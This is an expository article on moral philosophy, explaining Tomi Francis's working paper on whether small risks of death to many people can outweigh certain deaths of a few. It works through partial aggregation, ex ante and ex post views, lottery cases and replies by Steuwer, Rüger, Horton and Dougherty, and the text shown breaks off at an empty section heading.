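# Tomi Francis on aggregating small risks of serious harms

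## One hundred certain deaths or a small risk to eight million people

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up an action's harms and benefits to different people and comparing the totals. Philosophers disagree about when this is legitimate, and much of the debate concerns cases in which the outcomes are known. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, the philosopher Tomi Francis (2024) considers uncertain harms, and asks whether a small risk of death to a great many people can matter more than the certain death of a few. The paper came out in October 2024 as working paper 21-2024 of the Global Priorities Institute, a University of Oxford research institute that closed at the end of July 2025. No journal seems to have published it since. In June 2026, PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, listed a journal for every paper on Francis's page except this one.

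The paper begins with a case called Deaths vs Risks of Death. Eight million New Yorkers face a one in ten thousand chance of a single event that would kill them all. One hundred Texans will certainly die unless someone rescues them. The rescuer, who knows all of these people by name, can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, but not both.

Eight million multiplied by one ten-thousandth is 800, so protecting New York prevents 800 deaths in expectation, while rescuing the Texans prevents 100. But the New Yorkers all share a single risk, so they will either all die or all survive. A rescuer who chooses New York lets a hundred people die and has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of saving nobody.

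Francis concedes that nobody will ever face this exact choice, but governments, donors and voters face similar ones. A government with a limited budget can pay for life-saving medical care now or prepare for a pandemic that will probably not come. A philanthropist can fund relief for a current disaster or preparation for later ones. Voters can ask whether civil defence against nuclear war deserves money that would otherwise save lives today. Francis concludes that the rescuer should protect the New Yorkers, and argues for this without assuming that harms to different people always add up.

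### Whether harms to different people add up

Full Aggregation is the view that harms to different people can always be added and compared as totals. On this view, the rescuer should generally protect New York, because 800 expected deaths there outweigh 100 certain deaths in Texas. Ex Ante Prioritarianism, which David McCarthy has defended, is a possible exception. It gives extra weight to people whose prospects are worse, and the Texans' prospects are as bad as they could be. Francis notes that if this extra weight is large enough, the theory may favor saving the Texans.

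Because Full Aggregation holds that only totals matter, it also implies that enough headaches outweigh a death. A rescuer who must choose should then prevent the headaches and let the person die, which many people find impossible to accept.

No Aggregation, which goes back to John Taurek's 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?", avoids the problem with the headaches because it holds that one should prevent a single serious harm before any number of lesser ones. Presumably the rescuer then saves the Texans. But suppose one person is about to break both legs and a million other people are about to break their left leg. Most people would want to help the million, and No Aggregation forbids it. Michael Otsuka suggested to Francis that, where a government is choosing, defenders of the view might support a general policy of saving the greater expected number, on the ground that such a policy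 improves everyone's prospects beforehand.

Partial Aggregation, also called limited aggregation, sits between the two. It holds that many lesser harms can outweigh a somewhat graver one, but no number of trivial harms can outweigh a serious one. For example, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the similar judgements that it is right to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden even if one person dies as a result, but wrong to let someone die to spare many people some very minor harm. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, observes that these judgements look inconsistent at first sight. A defender has to explain why harms can be added up in one case but not in the other.

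### Voorhoeve's four steps

The most popular explanation is Alex Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims View. It works with claims, a claim being a person's moral ground for protection from a harm. In the form that Francis uses, it has four steps:

1. Each person who stands to suffer a harm has a claim against it, and the claim is as strong as the harm is large.
2. Claims compete when the rescuer cannot satisfy them together.
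3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest individual claim that competes with it. Otherwise it is irrelevant and drops out.
4. The rescuer should choose the action that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve's own version also makes a claim stronger when the person is worse off to begin with, a refinement that Francis leaves aside. Step 3 compares one person with one other person, which matters for everything that follows. The number of people affects the result only afterwards, at step 4.

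In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar uses two characters, Xavier and Yolanda, to set out Voorhoeve's explanation of why a headache doesn't count against a life. Xavier will die unless someone helps him, and Yolanda will have a headache. If the choice were Yolanda's, she would have a duty to put up with the headache so that Xavier could live, so she cannot complain when somebody else makes that choice for her. The same is true of each other person with a headache, so there are no complaints to add up. But nobody has a duty to give up both legs to save a stranger's life, so claims to keep one's legs do count against Xavier's.

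Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 1, from losing a leg 0.3 and from a headache 0.00001. Suppose also that a claim counts only if it is at least one tenth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. A rescuer can either save one person's life or prevent four other people from each losing a leg. Each leg claim counts because it exceeds 0.1, and together they add up to 1.2, which is more than 1, so the rescuer should save the legs. With three people the total would be 0.9, and the rescuer should save the life.

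If we replace the legs with a million headaches, their combined strength is 10, equivalent to ten deaths on this scale, so Full Aggregation clearly favours preventing the headaches. Voorhoeve's view compares each headache with the death separately. A headache falls short of the bar by a factor of ten thousand, so it doesn't count against the death, and adding a billion more headaches would not change this. Headaches can still count against smaller harms. A headache would just clear the bar against an injury with a strength of 0.0001, and eleven headaches would outweigh that injury.

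Tomlin has found an ambiguity in step 3. When one side has both grave and slight claims, it is unclear whether to compare a slight claim with the strongest claim on the opposing side or with the strongest claim on either side. The problem does not arise in Francis's case, because the Texans are all in the same position as one another, and so are the New Yorkers.

### An assumption that others dispute

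Francis assumes Partial Aggregation and does not defend it, beyond remarking that many people find its verdicts extremely plausible. The conclusion about New York is therefore conditional on that view, and is aimed at readers who already think that no number of headaches outweighs a death. Most readers who favour Full Aggregation will already have reached the same verdict by multiplying the risk by the number of people.

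Joe Horton challenged this assumption in 2018, arguing that every view of this kind faces a fatal dilemma. Either a winning group can become the losing one even though it gains more claims than its rival, and claims at least as strong, or two winning groups can lose when they are combined and compared with the two groups they beat, also combined. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart (2025) replies that the first result would be devastating but a well-designed view avoids it, and that the second is unavoidable but tolerable.

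Suppose, in Hart's hospital example, that four lost limbs weigh as much as one death. Then the hospital should save five people from losing a limb rather than save one dying man. In a separate choice, it should save a thousand people from losing a finger rather than save a hundred from paraplegia. But if it must save either the dying man and the hundred or the five and the thousand, it should save the dying man and the hundred. Hart's explanation is that in the combined choice, the limb claims should be matched with the paraplegia claims, because these are closest in strength. This leaves no limb claims to outweigh the death, and the death makes the finger claims irrelevant. The explanation is coherent, but it implies that what the hospital owes its patients depends on which of them it must save together. Someone who cannot accept that has a reason to return to Full Aggregation without needing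 the rest of Francis's argument.

### What a risk of death weighs

In Deaths vs Risks of Death, the rescuer cannot complete the first step of Voorhoeve's view, which is to determine the strength of each person's claim. A claim's strength is the size of the harm the person will suffer without help. Each Texan has a claim of 1, but a New Yorker's claim depends on whether the catastrophe is coming, which the rescuer does not know. If it is coming, each New Yorker also has a claim of 1, all of these claims are relevant, and they outweigh the Texans' by eight million to one hundred. If it is not coming, the New Yorkers have nothing at stake and no claims. So the rescuer should protect New York if the catastrophe is coming and save the Texans if it is not, but someone who knows only the odds cannot use that advice.

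Treating every risk of death as if it were a death would settle the matter, but it has absurd implications. Lazar points out that anyone who drives to the shops runs a very small risk of killing an innocent person, and that this is permissible even if they only want popcorn and chocolate. Or suppose that a rescuer can either remove one person's risk of dying or spare a great many people a headache they would otherwise certainly get. If the risk is one in two, the right choice is hard to see, but Lazar holds that as the risk shrinks, the rescuer must at some point prevent the headaches instead. A claim must therefore weaken somehow as the harm becomes less probable, and the two standard views differ over how.

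The ex ante view measures each person's claim by their expected loss before the outcome is known. Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar have defended versions of it. On the invented scale, a New Yorker's claim is 1 × 1/10,000, or 0.0001. To count against a Texan's claim, it would have to reach 0.1, a thousand times higher. So none of the eight million claims counts, although together they would have come to 800, and the Texans' claims prevail.

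Enlarging the threatened group makes no difference. If eight billion people faced the same risk, the expected deaths would rise to 800,000, yet none of their claims would count against a single Texan's. The problem also arises with larger risks. If each New Yorker had a 9 per cent chance of dying, there would be 720,000 expected deaths, but with the bar at one tenth, none of these claims would count either. A defender could lower the bar, but it would have to fall to 0.0001 for a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death to count. A certain harm only ten times as bad as a headache would then also count against a death, which is close to what Partial Aggregation was meant to rule out.

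On the ex post ("afterwards") view, the claims against an action depend on the harms that will result, whoever suffers them, and not on each person's prospects. Suppose an action is certain to gravely harm someone, but nobody can tell whom. On the ex ante view there may be only many weak claims against the action, but on the ex post view there is a strong one, and the rescuer should treat the situation just as if the victim's name were known. T. M. Scanlon, Sophia Reibetanz and Otsuka have developed versions of this approach.

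Many ex post views also favour the Texans, even though the harm facing the New Yorkers is death on an enormous scale. On these views, when there is only a small chance that anyone will be harmed, the claims against that harm are all small, and a claim against certain death makes them irrelevant. In Francis's case, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that no New Yorker dies. Otsuka may be an exception, because he has written that what becomes relevant is the expected number of people who would suffer the harm. But Francis hesitates to count him as favouring the New Yorkers, because Otsuka's own examples are not cases in which there is only a small chance that anyone suffers.

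The common versions of both views imply that we should save the Texans, so anyone who accepts Partial Aggregation seems committed to saving them. Emma Curran has made the same point about small chances of benefiting future generations. Francis thinks both views are mistaken, for different reasons, and tests each with lotteries.

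## The lottery cases against the two standard views

In Deaths vs Risks of Death, a rescuer who protects New York will probably save nobody, which may be why saving the Texans seems attractive. Francis tests the ex ante view on a case without this feature, Identified vs Statistical Lives. Eight million New Yorkers enter a lottery that will pick 800 of them at random, and those 800 will die unless the rescuer saves them. The rescuer can instead save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. If the rescuer saves Ted, 800 New Yorkers are certain to die, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

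On the ex ante view, the rescuer should still save Ted. Before the draw, each New Yorker has an 800 in eight million chance of dying, or one in ten thousand. Each claim is therefore 0.0001 on the invented scale, the same as when the New Yorkers shared a single risk, and far below the 0.1 needed to count against Ted's. The strength of a claim depends only on that person's own prospects, so it makes no difference that 800 deaths are now certain.

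A second version makes the disparity much larger. One quintillion Andromedans, who have the same moral status as humans, enter a lottery that will kill one trillion of them, so each has a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The rescuer can save the trillion or prevent Ted from losing his left hand. If Ted's claim has a strength of 0.2, an Andromedan's claim must have a strength of at least 0.02 to count against it. Each has a strength of only 0.000001, so the rescuer saves Ted's hand. Francis regards this as a reductio, a consequence absurd enough to refute the view that implies it. It may matter somewhat that Ted is certain to die without help while each of the others has only a small chance of dying, but not enough to justify saving one life instead of 800.

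### Defences of the ex ante view

Johann Frick, one of the view's main defenders, agrees that it sometimes goes too far. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses Frick's example of Jones, a miner trapped underground. The money for his rescue could instead reduce 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would save two lives in expectation. Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000 other miners, the expected saving is 20 lives, and Frick accepts that if the number is large enough, we should let Jones die. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of moral reason. "Reasons of equity" come from the claims of individuals and usually favour identified people, but reasons to improve people's wellbeing can outweigh them.

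Francis replies that we cannot simply add up the reasons of wellbeing, since enough headaches would then outweigh a death again, as Frick recognises. But a theory that adds up deaths against deaths, and refuses to add up headaches against deaths, would already be the version of Partial Aggregation for risky cases that we were looking for. Francis doubts that reasons of equity would then explain anything further. A pluralist might answer that they explain why Jones takes priority over two expected deaths. The pluralist would still need a theory of the reasons of wellbeing, and that theory would have to disagree with the ex ante view in Ted's case.

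Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, defends the ex ante verdict, but only where the chances are objective, meaning that nothing has yet settled who the victim will be. Suppose a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. That person already has a full claim, even if nobody can name them. If a roulette wheel will pick the victim indeterministically, each Californian has only a tiny claim. Francis's lotteries are also indeterministic, so this distinction does not strengthen the New Yorkers' claims. In Steuwer's closest parallel, the wheel will kill ten of forty million Californians unless we let Bob Johnson lose a leg, and Steuwer thinks we may save the leg.

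One of his arguments is that the opposite verdict makes our preferences circular. Suppose we would save the ten lives rather than Bob's leg. We would also vaccinate all of California against a disease that causes a two-month limp, even if the vaccine killed about ten people, so we rank preventing the limps above saving ten lives. But we would save Bob's leg rather than prevent the limps, so each option ranks below one of the others. Francis answers that Partial Aggregation produces such circles even without risk. On the invented scale, four lost legs (1.2) outweigh a death (1), and a hundred injuries with a strength of 0.05 each (5 in total) outweigh four lost legs. Yet the death outweighs the hundred injuries, because each of them is too weak to count against it. Anyone who accepts Partial Aggregation must already tolerate such circles, so this one is no special reason to abandon the 800.

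Steuwer also argues that describing the choice as ten deaths against one leg already assumes the ex post view. He thinks we should describe it as a small reduction in risk for each of forty million people, against one leg. None of the forty million, he says, could refuse to call an ambulance for Bob on the grounds that it had a one in four million chance of running them over. Francis replies that both descriptions are accurate. If the rescuer saves Ted, eight million people face small risks, and it is also true that 800 of them will die, so mentioning the deaths does not beg the question.

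That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight the second fact should have. Steuwer himself gives it some, since he allows that enough statistical deaths could override Bob's claim, much as many philosophers think the threat of catastrophe can justify violating someone's rights. So he could agree with Francis about what to do when a trillion deaths are weighed against Ted's hand, and disagree only about whether the Andromedans' claims are the reason.

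### What happens when the names come out

Rüger argues against the ex ante view with cases that vary what the rescuer knows and when. In one example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is made of weaker glass. He will either shoot the hostage in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with a disfigurement that lowers their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, her claim is far stronger than anyone else's and we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, and neither we nor the hostages know who is where, each hostage's expected wellbeing is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. So on Frick's version of the view, we should let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference. Letting someone die to spare 25 others a relatively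 minor harm also looks like the aggregation that its opponents wanted to avoid.

Steuwer's version avoids this example because the identity of the person in the weak box is already settled, but it still faces a related objection from Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*. That objection also applies to indeterministic lotteries. Before the New York draw, the rescuer should save Ted, according to the ex ante view. After the draw, 800 particular people face certain death and all of their claims count, so on the same view the rescuer should save them instead. The rescuer can foresee this reversal, because it happens whichever 800 people are drawn. Rüger thinks we should reject a theory on which we should choose an option even though, by the theory's own standards, every possible result of that option is worse than every possible result of the alternative.

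### Three lotteries and 99 million broken fingers

The ex post view gives the right answer in Ted's case, since 800 people will die, whoever they are. A common objection is that it would forbid some sensible policies. Suppose a vaccine would protect one hundred million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would give each child an independent one in a million risk of death. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, but about a hundred children will die, so the ex post view seems to rule it out. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive. An ex post theorist can reply that vaccination turns out not to have been in the interests of the children who die, and that their actual interests matter more than their prospects did. Alec Walen has suggested another reply, that people who stand to gain from a package of benefits and risks may waive their claims against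 the risks.

Francis therefore uses three lotteries to make a different objection. Each has 100 million numbered tickets, and whoever holds the winning number dies. The rescuer can stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger, but not both.

| Case | Who enters | Risk to each entrant | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Lottery | 99 million people with one ticket each | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
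| Unfair Lottery | Ted alone, with 99 million tickets | 99% | 99% |
| Single-Person Fair Lottery | Bill alone, with one ticket | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

Suppose a broken finger has a strength of 0.01. The broken fingers then have a total strength of 990,000, far more than that of one death, but no single broken finger counts against a nearly certain death.

In Unfair Lottery, the rescuer should save Ted, because his claim of 0.99 makes the fingers irrelevant. An ex post theorist has to say the same about Fair Lottery, where a death is just as likely but the victim's identity is unknown. Sophia Reibetanz would avoid this by using the ex post approach only when it is certain that somebody will suffer the harm. But then selling the last million tickets in Fair Lottery, which makes a death certain, would completely change how we should think about the case. Francis, like Rüger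 and Steuwer, finds it implausible that moving from very likely to certain could matter so much.

In Single-Person Fair Lottery, by contrast, the finger claims must be relevant. Francis notes that in the United States there is roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips, and some of the victims are pedestrians. Yet we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital. Bill's risk is only a tenth as large, so the rescuer may leave him exposed to it and prevent the broken fingers.

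### How the contradiction arises

The objection to the ex post view depends on the separateness of persons, the idea that nobody experiences the sum of different people's harms. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's illustration of two people in a room, each with an equally intense toothache. We can say that the room contains twice as much pain as either person feels, but nobody feels that total. Francis draws two principles from the separateness of persons.

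Only Individuals Have Claims is the principle that claims belong to individuals, not groups, because a group has no point of view from which to press a claim. The Individualist Restriction on Claims is the principle that neither a claim's strength nor whether it counts can depend on how many equally strong claims compete with it, provided at least one does, or on whether the rescuer can satisfy it together with other people's claims. The Restriction still allows numbers to matter once we have settled which claims count, so a rescuer can save five lives rather than one. It is even compatible with Full Aggregation.

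The contradiction follows in five steps:

1. In Single-Person Fair Lottery, the finger claims are relevant even though they compete with Bill's claim.
2. Bill's risk is the same in Fair Lottery. The other entrants' claims can be satisfied together with his, but under the Restriction this cannot make his claim stronger. The same holds for every other entrant.
3. Since only individuals have claims, Fair Lottery contains no further claim against the 99 per cent chance that somebody dies.
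4. The finger claims therefore compete with 99 million claims, each exactly as strong as Bill's. Under the Restriction, if they are relevant against one such claim, they are relevant against 99 million.
5. So the finger claims are relevant in Fair Lottery, and the ex post theorist has to say that they are not.

Frick had earlier made a similar objection, asking why someone who dies in the lottery should have a stronger claim just because someone else would probably have died in their place. The argument also has an uncomfortable result. It implies that the rescuer in Fair Lottery should prevent the broken fingers and accept a 99 per cent chance of a death.

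### Judging each outcome separately

An ex post theorist could say that the five steps use the wrong notion of a claim. Perhaps we should decide which claims count in each possible draw, then weight the results by their probability. These claims depend on which ticket is drawn, so they can satisfy the Restriction.

But in one draw out of a hundred nobody dies, and in those draws nothing competes with the finger injuries. Weighted by probability, the finger injuries come to 990,000 × 0.01, or 9,900, while the death comes to only 0.99. On this view, the rescuer should therefore prevent the finger injuries even in Unfair Lottery, where Ted is almost certain to die. Francis knows of nobody who accepts the view.

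In *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, Steuwer (2022) develops the problem into a dilemma. Anne is trapped in a mine and almost certainly alive, but the money for her rescue could instead cure many sore throats. If we judge relevance separately within each possibility, the small chance that she is already dead lets the sore throats count, and enough of them outweigh her life. Since no real rescue is certain to succeed, limits on aggregation would almost never apply in practice.

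The alternative is to compare claims across possibilities. But then, even if Anne is almost certainly dead, the small chance that she is alive means that her claim excludes those of any number of people with moderate chronic pain. Weakening each claim in proportion to its probability before comparing them solves that problem, but it brings back the preference for identified victims that ex post views were supposed to avoid. Suppose a sinking ship carried 10,000 people, at most one of whom is still alive, and there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody is. Each person's claim is reduced to 1/20,000 of its full strength, which is too weak to exclude small benefits to a large group. The claim of a single known passenger with a 50 per cent chance of being alive would exclude those benefits.

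One could treat the 10,000 possibilities as a single one in which "someone" is alive. Steuwer objects that this assumes identities don't matter, which is what an ex post theorist needs to show. Treating them as one also fails if each passenger faces a different harm, one losing a limb and another becoming paraplegic, because these possibilities differ morally.

### A claim that belongs to "someone"

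Michael Otsuka answers more directly. Each entrant in Fair Lottery will probably survive, but someone will very likely die, and that person will be a real individual, not a fiction or a group. We should therefore give this person a strong claim even though we cannot say who they are.

Francis asks who holds the claim. Suppose it is Bill, because his number will come up, and suppose he has the same ticket when he enters alone. If he also has a strong claim when he enters alone, it must be because his number will come up, which a rescuer who doesn't know the result cannot take into account. If he has no strong claim when he enters alone, the strength of his claim in Fair Lottery depends on the presence of other people, which the Restriction forbids. The same reasoning applies to every other entrant, and none of the 99 million people faces a 99 per cent risk.

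Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, raises a related worry from within the ex post view. Suppose you must either fire a six-chamber revolver with one bullet in it at a person in front of you, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because the person in front of you certainly exists, while there may be nobody in the box to have a claim. The claim of "whoever dies" in Fair Lottery has a milder form of this weakness, because there is a one in a hundred chance that nobody dies.

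A defender of Otsuka could reply that it is indeterminate who holds the strong claim, just as it can be settled before a raffle that someone will win, but not who. Francis grants that the separateness of persons requires only that a claim belong to somebody or other, even if it is indeterminate who. But Bill definitely has no strong claim when he enters alone, or else it would be indeterminate whether we may drive to the hospital. By the Restriction, he definitely has none in Fair Lottery either. The same argument applies to each of the 99 million entrants, so nobody holds the strong claim, even indeterminately. The reply therefore fails if we accept the Restriction, but a defender of Otsuka has a clear reason not to accept it.

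### Which premise to give up

An ex post theorist could deny that the fingers count against Bill's tiny risk, but would then struggle to justify the drive to the hospital. It would be hard to reconcile claims that belong to no one with any concern for separate persons. That leaves the Individualist Restriction, which Francis calls the crux of the argument.

Without the Restriction, ex post theorists also lose the usual reply to Full Aggregation. Defenders of Full Aggregation say that headaches should count against a death because together they are worse. The usual reply is that a claim must be strong enough on its own to count, however many others there are. Francis challenges ex post theorists to find a reply that doesn't rely on the Restriction.

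Rüger's earlier work contains the beginnings of an argument for combining risks that lead to one person's death while still refusing to combine headaches. Adding people to a lottery makes it more likely that someone will die, but adding people with headaches never makes anyone's suffering worse. Francis could reply that no entrant's own prospects get worse when others join. The dispute would then be over whether respecting people as separate individuals means considering the risk each person faces or the harm one of them will suffer.

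Even if Rüger is right about this, his view doesn't favor the New Yorkers. For each option, Rüger takes the strongest claim that anyone would have against it in each possible outcome, averages these claims by probability, and chooses the option with the lowest average. This gives the ex post verdicts in all three lotteries. But if a million people share a one in a million risk of all dying together, the average is only a millionth of a claim against death, so Rüger's view favors saving one person's leg instead. By the same calculation, the average is 0.0001 for the New Yorkers and 1 for the Texans.

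Counting expected deaths, as Otsuka does, could favour New York, but Steuwer objects that it requires adding up tiny claims. In his example, a gas has a one in forty million chance of killing all forty million Californians. The expected loss is one life, the same as when a wheel is certain to kill one of them, but with the gas even the worst-off Californian has only a one in forty million chance of dying. To give the gas the same weight as the wheel, an ex post theorist has to add up forty million tiny claims, and then explain why we may not do the same with headaches.

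## Francis's proposal, worked through and tested

Steuwer asks how anyone can add up tiny risks of death but not headaches. On Francis's proposal, the answer is that a small risk of death counts because of the harm it is a risk of. The paper's main thesis, Small Risks Are Relevant, is that a claim against even a small risk of a harm is relevant to a claim against the certainty of that harm, other things being equal.

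Francis derives the thesis in three steps, which work for any harm and not only for death:

1. Eight hundred of eight million New Yorkers, drawn at random, will suffer a harm unless the rescuer helps them instead of sparing Ted the same harm. The rescuer should help the 800, and the reason is that the New Yorkers' claims are relevant to Ted's.
2. Each New Yorker's claim would still be relevant if that person were alone in the lottery. Under the Individualist Restriction, a claim cannot gain or lose relevance because the rescuer could satisfy other claims along with it.
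3. For the same reason, the claim stays relevant if the other New Yorkers return but now share one fate, with a one in ten thousand chance that they all suffer the harm and otherwise none of them does. Nobody's own risk has changed. If the harm is death, this is the choice between New York and Texas.

Step 1 requires agreement that we should save the 800 because their claims are relevant. Someone who saves them for another reason, as Frick does when he appeals to wellbeing, has not granted that relevance, and the later steps rely on it. Steps 2 and 3 also depend on the Restriction, so an ex post theorist who has given it up can accept Step 1 without accepting them.

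Francis also supports the proposal without relying on lotteries. Frances Kamm and Voorhoeve have suggested that a claim is irrelevant only if it would be disrespectful to cite it as a reason for leaving a stronger claim unmet. It seems disrespectful to tell a dying man that we preferred to cure some sore throats, but not to tell the Texans that eight million other people were in danger of dying, even if the decision was wrong. This is an intuition about a single case, but it usefully separates whether the New Yorkers' claims count from whether they outweigh the Texans' claims.

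### Three kinds of strength

The thesis creates a puzzle. A small risk of death must be strong enough to count against a certain death. But when Bill is alone in the lottery, his small risk of death must be too weak to stop the broken fingers from counting. Francis points out that Voorhoeve's view uses a single number, the strength of a claim, for three purposes. The puzzle disappears if the view can use different numbers for different purposes.

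| Kind of strength | What it determines | What fixes it | A New Yorker's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | How much the claim adds to the total once it counts | Expected loss | 0.0001 |
| Relevance-retaining | Whether the claim still counts when it competes with stronger ones | The worst harm the person might suffer | 1 |
| Irrelevance-making | Whether the claim stops competing claims from counting | Expected loss | 0.0001 |

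The resulting theory is the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View. It keeps Voorhoeve's four steps but applies them to claims against risks of harm, with the strengths fixed as in the table. A claim is relevant if its relevance-retaining strength is great enough compared with the irrelevance-making strength of each competing claim. The rescuer should still choose the action that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their aggregative strength.

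Let a death be 1 again and keep the bar at one tenth, but lower a broken finger from 0.01 to 0.001, which makes it harder for broken fingers to count. A Texan's claim has an irrelevance-making strength of 1, so a competing claim counts only if its relevance-retaining strength is at least 0.1. Each New Yorker's claim has a relevance-retaining strength of 1, because the worst that can happen to them is death. All eight million claims therefore count, and they total 800 against the Texans' 100, so the rescuer should protect New York.

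In Unfair Lottery, Ted's 99 per cent risk of death has an irrelevance-making strength of 0.99, so the threshold for relevance is a tenth of that, 0.099. A broken finger, at 0.001, is well below the threshold, so the rescuer should save Ted however many fingers are at stake. In Fair Lottery, no entrant has an expected loss of more than one hundred-millionth of a death, and a broken finger is far above a tenth of that. The claims to avoid a broken finger therefore count, and they add up to 99,000, compared with 0.99 for the entrants' claims. The rescuer should prevent the broken fingers, although someone will almost certainly die.

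Francis makes some of these choices for simplicity, and a more complicated version could give identified people like Ted some limited priority. The simple version has two further advantages. First, in a choice between two options, nobody has a claim against a package of risks and benefits that is good for them on balance, so we may vaccinate the hundred million children even though about a hundred will die. Second, moderate benefits can still count even if, in a chaotic world, anything we do will eventually lead to serious harm to somebody. They would never count if such harms could exclude lesser claims. But an ordinary action makes no dramatic difference to any particular person's prospects, so on this theory it creates no claim strong enough to exclude others.

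Lazar argued that a theory mixing the two standard views could not work if it compared people only one at a time. Suppose Xavier has a 90 per cent risk of a headache and other people have small risks of death. If each risk of death has the full weight of a death, Xavier has no claim, even against one person's one in a billion risk. If each has only its discounted weight, the others may have no claims, even when there are so many of them that thousands will die. Lazar therefore lets the combined interests of a group decide whether an individual has a claim. The three kinds of strength allow another solution, in which a risk of death has its full weight when we ask whether it counts, and its discounted weight when we ask whether the headache counts.

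### Migraines in Texas and a death in California

Francis then considers a harder version of Fair Lottery. One Californian, chosen at random from the whole population, will be killed, and everyone in Texas will have a migraine. The rescuer can prevent either the death or the migraines. With forty million Californians, each has an expected loss of only 0.000000025, too little to exclude anything. Even if a migraine is no worse than a headache, which is a loss of 0.00001, thirty million migraines total 300. Francis's proposal therefore implies that the rescuer should let the Californian die, as does the standard ex ante view.

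Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no version of Partial Aggregation can be adequate, and two of his arguments apply directly here. First, it would be bizarre to put a known person's life above any number of migraines but let migraines outweigh a life when nobody knows whose it will be. Second, Partial Aggregation is supposed to capture the intuition that we should prevent a death rather than any number of trivial harms, and a theory that abandons that intuition whenever the victim is random has not really captured it.

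Francis replies to the first argument that the cases differ in a way that matters, because a person who is certain to die without help has a powerful complaint against being abandoned and no individual Californian does. The Individualist Restriction supports this, as it did in Fair Lottery. Migraines count against one Californian's tiny risk, so they must also count when forty million people face that risk.

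Francis replies to the second argument with the example of in-flight entertainment. According to one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. The market for in-flight entertainment systems is worth three to ten billion dollars a year, or roughly 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Francis warns that the true number could be very different, since high-tech components may pollute less per dollar than a car does, but needs to assume only that at least one person dies. It is far from obvious that we should stop making the systems. Stopping would seem much more plausible if making them instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year. Francis concludes that we can have the intuition about known victims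 without having it about statistical ones.

The example shows less than this, because the two versions differ in other ways. The pollution from a seat-back screen mixes with pollution from everything else, and nobody could trace a death to it even afterwards, whereas the chemical kills people we can identify. Our reactions may depend on how directly an action kills rather than on whether we know the victim beforehand. In the Californian case, somebody will be chosen and killed, and we will know who it was.

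In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu sets out the cases behind Horton's argument and suggests a different reply. Suppose you can cure someone's headache by snapping your fingers, at a tiny risk of killing somebody else. Defenders of Partial Aggregation think you should. But they think you should not snap your fingers if this would cure a huge number of headaches and kill one random member of an equally large group. Now imagine a long row of buttons, each with the same effect as the first snap. If you may press each button, it seems that you may press them all, which amounts to the second snap.

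Francis's theory avoids the contradiction by allowing the second snap. Wu instead denies that a series of choices must be right as a whole if each is right on its own, and shows that defenders of Partial Aggregation have to deny this even in cases without risk. Suppose they think it right to save 40 arms rather than two lives on Monday, 1,600 fingers rather than 80 arms on Tuesday, and one life rather than 3,200 fingers on Wednesday. Together, these choices save one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, while the opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

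So the Individualist Restriction, not Horton's argument, forces us to let the Californian die. Francis accepts that readers who still think we must prevent the death may conclude that they should reject the Restriction.

### Repeating a tolerable risk

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, considers cases where the same person bears the headache and the risk of death, whereas in Horton's cases different people bear them. He starts from the plausible claims that we may not cure many people's headaches rather than save somebody else's life, and that we may expose someone to a negligible risk of death for a small benefit to that same person. Suppose a patient has swallowed poison. One antidote is certain to save her but leaves her with a headache. The other also cures the headache, but has a one in a billion chance of doing nothing.

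If we may give one patient the chancy antidote, it seems that we may also give it to the next, whose risk is independent of the first patient's. In a long enough series, it becomes nearly certain that about one patient in every billion will die while the rest are spared a headache. Dougherty adds that if it is wrong to bring about some distribution of harms and benefits, it is also wrong to make that distribution nearly certain. The two claims therefore conflict, and he leaves open which to give up. In *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, Kirkpatrick (2017) replies that the argument relies on an ambiguity, and that we may be permitted to take each risk without being permitted to take all of them.

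On Francis's theory the long series is permissible, because no patient has a claim against an antidote that improves her prospects. Dougherty tests a reply of this kind on a case in which a billion people have swallowed the poison. We can make a billion vials of an antidote that saves everyone but leaves them with headaches. Or we can make one fewer vial of an antidote that also cures headaches, and choose at random who goes without. On the invented scale, the second option gives each person a benefit of 0.00001 for an added risk worth 0.000000001. Nobody has a claim against it, so we should choose it by the same reasoning that permits the vaccine, and the person who goes without a vial will die.

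Dougherty thinks this would be wrong whether or not we knew beforehand who would go without, which is the opposite of what Francis infers from in-flight entertainment. He concedes that his argument has no force for readers who don't share his intuitions. Neither example settles the matter, but the roulette wheel is the cleaner test because it changes only whether we know who the victim is.

### Who is Superman?

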